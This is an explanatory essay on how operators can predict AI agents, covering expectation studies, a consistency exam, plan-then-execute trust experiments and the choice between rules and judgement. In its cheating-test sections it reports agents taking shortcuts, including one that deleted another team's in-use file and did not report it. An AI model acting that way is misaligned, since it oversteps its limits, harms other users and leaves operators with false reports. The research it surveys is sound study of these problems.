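An aiming aid does one job, and a player can learn how it behaves in a few minutes. An operator who asks an AI agent to book a trip or clear out a shared disk lets the agent decide most of how to do it. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists what sets such agents apart from earlier tools: they plan jobs with several steps, explain themselves, keep up long exchanges, revise their own work and act independently. Most run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text.

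Findings from simpler machines are harder to apply to these agents. Because a simpler machine does the same task every time, an inspector can learn that it misjudges photographs taken at night, but an agent may never get the same job twice. Its response to an identical request can also vary, because the software usually chooses its words partly at random. An update can change where it makes errors, as Bansal and colleagues found with simpler systems. An agent may also succeed at a very difficult task and then fail at an easy one, so the operator's own sense of difficulty can mislead her.

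### How people guess what a model can do

We can safely assume that a colleague who can solve differential equations can also add up a bill. People make the same kind of inference about language models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another, across 79 kinds of task, and compared people's expectations with how models performed.

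When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. A weak model makes obvious mistakes, so people don't use it for much. When people see a strong model answer well, they use it more widely, including on questions it gets wrong. A more reliable model can therefore leave an operator worse off if her expectations rise faster than the model improves.

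In the same year, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested several families of models for *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too, but people could not safely stop checking the answers at any level of difficulty. The newer models declined fewer questions than the older ones and gave more wrong answers that looked sensible. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concluded that "user supervision to correct errors is not the solution", because people rely on the models too much and overlook their errors.

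### Right once and right every time

Models have improved a great deal since 2024. To measure what still goes wrong, Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) wrote 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and the team put each question to 18 models six times.

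The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. A stricter score required 16 correct answers, four for each of the four variants. The five best models averaged 86% on this score. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%, and the weakest of the 18 models reached 19%.

The stricter score penalises even occasional mistakes. If a model answers a question correctly in *c* of its six runs, the chance that four runs picked from the six are all correct is

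C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on single answers but only 5/15, or 33%, on this measure. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four variants. Small differences between models therefore grow. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

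A low score could mean that a model is erratic or that it always fails on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions, and right all four times on 97.5%. It gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on about 0.4% of questions, compared with 31% for the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An operator who asked every question twice would discover many of the weaker model's mistakes, but far fewer of the stronger model's unless its wrong answers differed from one another.

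Failures that repeat should be easier to learn, but these are scattered. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four variants. A model might count the mugs correctly in three pictures and get the fourth wrong every time. People learned where Marvin, the factory-game system, would fail because "small circles" described all of its errors, but nobody has found an equally short description of these models' failures.

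Broader patterns help only a little. Misreading images caused about 73% of the wrong answers, but 58% of the questions included an image, so an operator who checked only those questions would still have to check more than half of the answers. Many mistakes were also hard to spot by eye, since 40% of the failures the researchers examined were off by one or had a single wrong element.

An operator's own sense of difficulty would be a poor guide to which of these questions a model would get right. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People found it easy to count objects and read text in images, which were among the models' weakest areas. But the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, which removed most of those that were easy for both people and models. In ordinary use, a question's difficulty for people is probably a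 better guide to whether a model will get it right.

The exam also consisted of single questions, and the models had no tools. An agent's job may involve dozens of steps, each of which can go wrong, although the agent may notice and correct some of its mistakes.

### Models from the same maker

An AI agent's maker is a poor guide to how the agent will behave, although people often judge unfamiliar machines this way. Firefighters, for example, may judge a new robot by the service that supplied it. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two Google models had very different results: Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

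Cheating here means taking a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several programming teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

These two models belong to different generations, so the gap partly reflects changes between versions. But models of the same generation also differed. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Neon. Each figure is an average over only 25 scenarios, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

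An average also doesn't show how predictable the cheating is. A model that cheated every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 8%, the same as one that cheated at random in 8% of all runs. Results for each scenario are therefore more useful to an operator than the overall rate.

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency score fell by 18 to 20 points when the Google researchers set it to reason less before answering. *Humanity's First Exam* also had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of its main results because Google had withdrawn the model and was redirecting requests to its successor. Someone who had learned how the old model behaved could have ended up working with a different one without changing anything.

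### Reading an agent's plan

An operator with no experience of an agent can still have it write a plan before it starts. If the plan is accurate, she can foresee what the agent will do and correct it beforehand. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this approach with 248 people recruited online.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, and did six everyday jobs in a simulation. For each job it wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as making a payment. One group of participants had no control over the agent. A second could approve or change each action as the agent carried out the plan, a third could edit the plan beforehand, and a fourth could do both.

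Participants in every group said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result, and later whether they trusted the execution. The experiment tested the effect of control over the agent, but it couldn't test the effect of seeing a plan because every group saw one.

The researchers expected that people with more control would calibrate their trust better, but they found no such improvement. The first three columns of figures below are for the group without control, and the last is for the group that could edit the plan and change the actions:

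| Job | Quality of the agent's plan (1 to 5) | People who trusted the plan | Correct result, no control | Correct result, full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 2 | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 90% |
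| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

People in the group without control trusted flawed plans 86% of the time and good ones 87% of the time. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a plan with the top rating or distrusted any other plan. All four groups scored about 50% on this measure, the same score a person would get by trusting all six plans.

The measure doesn't always match what people were judging. The credit card plan was imperfect but usually led to a correct result, so the people who trusted it were mostly right. The trip plan got the top rating, yet the agent usually went on to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. But participants' trust looks even less accurate when compared with results, since it stayed between 79% and 94% while the agent's success ranged from 0% to 98%.

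He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible. All the plans were clearly organised and covered most of what the job required, and one participant who rarely edited them explained that "they looked fine". This explanation is reasonable but untested. To test it, the experimenters would have had to give some people the same flawed plans in a less polished form.

Some of the flaws were also hard to see without knowing how the agent worked. In the currency job, the plan put two transactions into one step. A human assistant would have carried out both, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it missed the second. The tutorial had explained this limit, but participants needed to remember it while reading the plan.

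Neither letting people edit the agent's plans nor giving them control over each action reliably improved results across all six jobs. People who could edit plans improved the currency plan slightly but made the good plans worse, and the alarm job then failed more often. Control over each action helped most with the trip, raising the success rate from about 5% to 22%. Both kinds of control made the work more demanding and left people less confident, but did not significantly change their ratings of the agent's predictability.

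Current models would make fewer of these mistakes, so the success rates are out of date. It is less clear that people have become better at spotting a flawed plan, and they may check less carefully when flaws are rare. Participants also earned only five pence extra for each good plan or correct result, so they may have read less closely than someone paying her own credit card bill would.

The experiment also shows that a plan is only a partial guide to what an agent will do. Even when the plan had the top rating, the agent got about a third of the jobs wrong, mostly because it filled in details incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

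### Rules or judgement

No plan or set of instructions covers everything. Lou and colleagues point out that people often struggle to say exactly what they want, so an agent needs some way to handle what they leave out. Its maker can give it fixed rules or train it to use judgement based on stated values.

Suppose an agent clearing out a shared file store follows the rule "never delete a file that anyone has opened in the past month". The operator can predict what it will do with any file and check afterwards whether it followed the rule. But the agent might delete a backup that nobody has needed to open for a year. An agent that cared about not harming other teams' work might keep the backup. It might also keep many useless files, and the operator would have trouble predicting which files it would consider important.

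Which agent is better depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that, out of 1,000 files, the first agent handles 950 correctly by its rules and asks her about the other 50. If each question takes her two minutes, she spends 100 minutes answering. The second agent never asks, and it gets 20 files wrong. Judgement then saves time only if the average mistake costs less than

100 / 20 = 5 minutes

If the second agent got only two files wrong, this figure would rise to 50 minutes. Better judgement therefore strengthens the case for using it, but rules are still the better choice if one wrong deletion loses another team a day's work. The calculation also assumes that the first agent recognises every case its rules don't fit, and it wouldn't recognise the forgotten backup as one.

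Anthropic weighs the same considerations in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. It accepts that rules are more predictable, that violations of them are easier to identify, and that it is harder to manipulate a model into breaking them. It still generally prefers judgement, which can adapt to new situations "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It also sets a few absolute limits where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as a ban on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties.

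Anthropic also argues that training a model on a narrow rule can have unforeseen effects. If developers train a model to always recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this doesn't serve them, the model may learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. It could then behave worse in situations unrelated to the rule. On this argument, a rule makes a model more predictable where the rule applies but possibly less predictable elsewhere.

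OpenAI moved in a similar direction in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026). It retired much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The October revision organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want. The revision still sets firm boundaries and keeps the models subject to human oversight.

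Both companies therefore combine rules with judgement, which resembles the limits that Klein and colleagues suggested for adaptive agents. Fixed rules make sense where mistakes would do the most harm. But a company's idea of a catastrophe may leave out things that matter greatly to one operator, such as losing her team's files, so she will often need to set limits of her own.

### From stated values to behaviour

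Roff and Danks thought soldiers needed to understand a partner in unfamiliar situations. An agent's published values seem to give operators this understanding, but only if the agent acts on those values and the operators can work out what they imply.

The cheating tests give some reason to doubt that reading about an agent's values is enough to predict how it will act. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Anthropic published its constitution before releasing either model, so an operator who had only read the document would have had no reason to expect one to cheat three times as often as the other. The tests used few scenarios, so the true difference could be smaller.

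Agents don't always follow explicit rules either. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that strict instructions not to cheat reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs. Still, an operator can easily tell when an agent has broken a rule. If an agent that is supposed to weigh honesty against care gives a vague answer, she may not be able to tell whether it has failed or just weighed them differently than she would have.

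Even an agent that always acts on its values can be hard to predict when those values conflict. Five values form ten pairs, and always putting one value first would settle only four of them. Neither company's document provides a complete ranking, and a complete ranking would work much like a set of rules. The operator therefore needs examples of what the agent has done in difficult cases to learn how it tends to weigh its values.

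A direct test would be to show some operators the agent's published values, others a record of what it did in 20 difficult cases, and others both, then ask them all to predict what it would do in new cases. If operators who had both predicted no better than those who had only the record, operators would do better to spend their time on examples. I expect the values to help most in cases unlike any in the record, where operators would otherwise have little evidence.

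Armed forces face a version of this problem now. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. A pilot would assign one of these jets a task and let it work out much of the flying, so she would need to know how it will respond if, for example, a threat appears between the two aircraft. The software need not be a language model, but it also has to deal with situations nobody specified in advance.

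The Air Force wants to be able to install mission software from different companies on the same aircraft. This would let it replace poor software without buying a new jet, but an aircraft that looks the same to a pilot could then behave differently. She would need to practise with each major version of the software before flying with it in combat, including in exercises where the aircraft's task conflicts with her safety.
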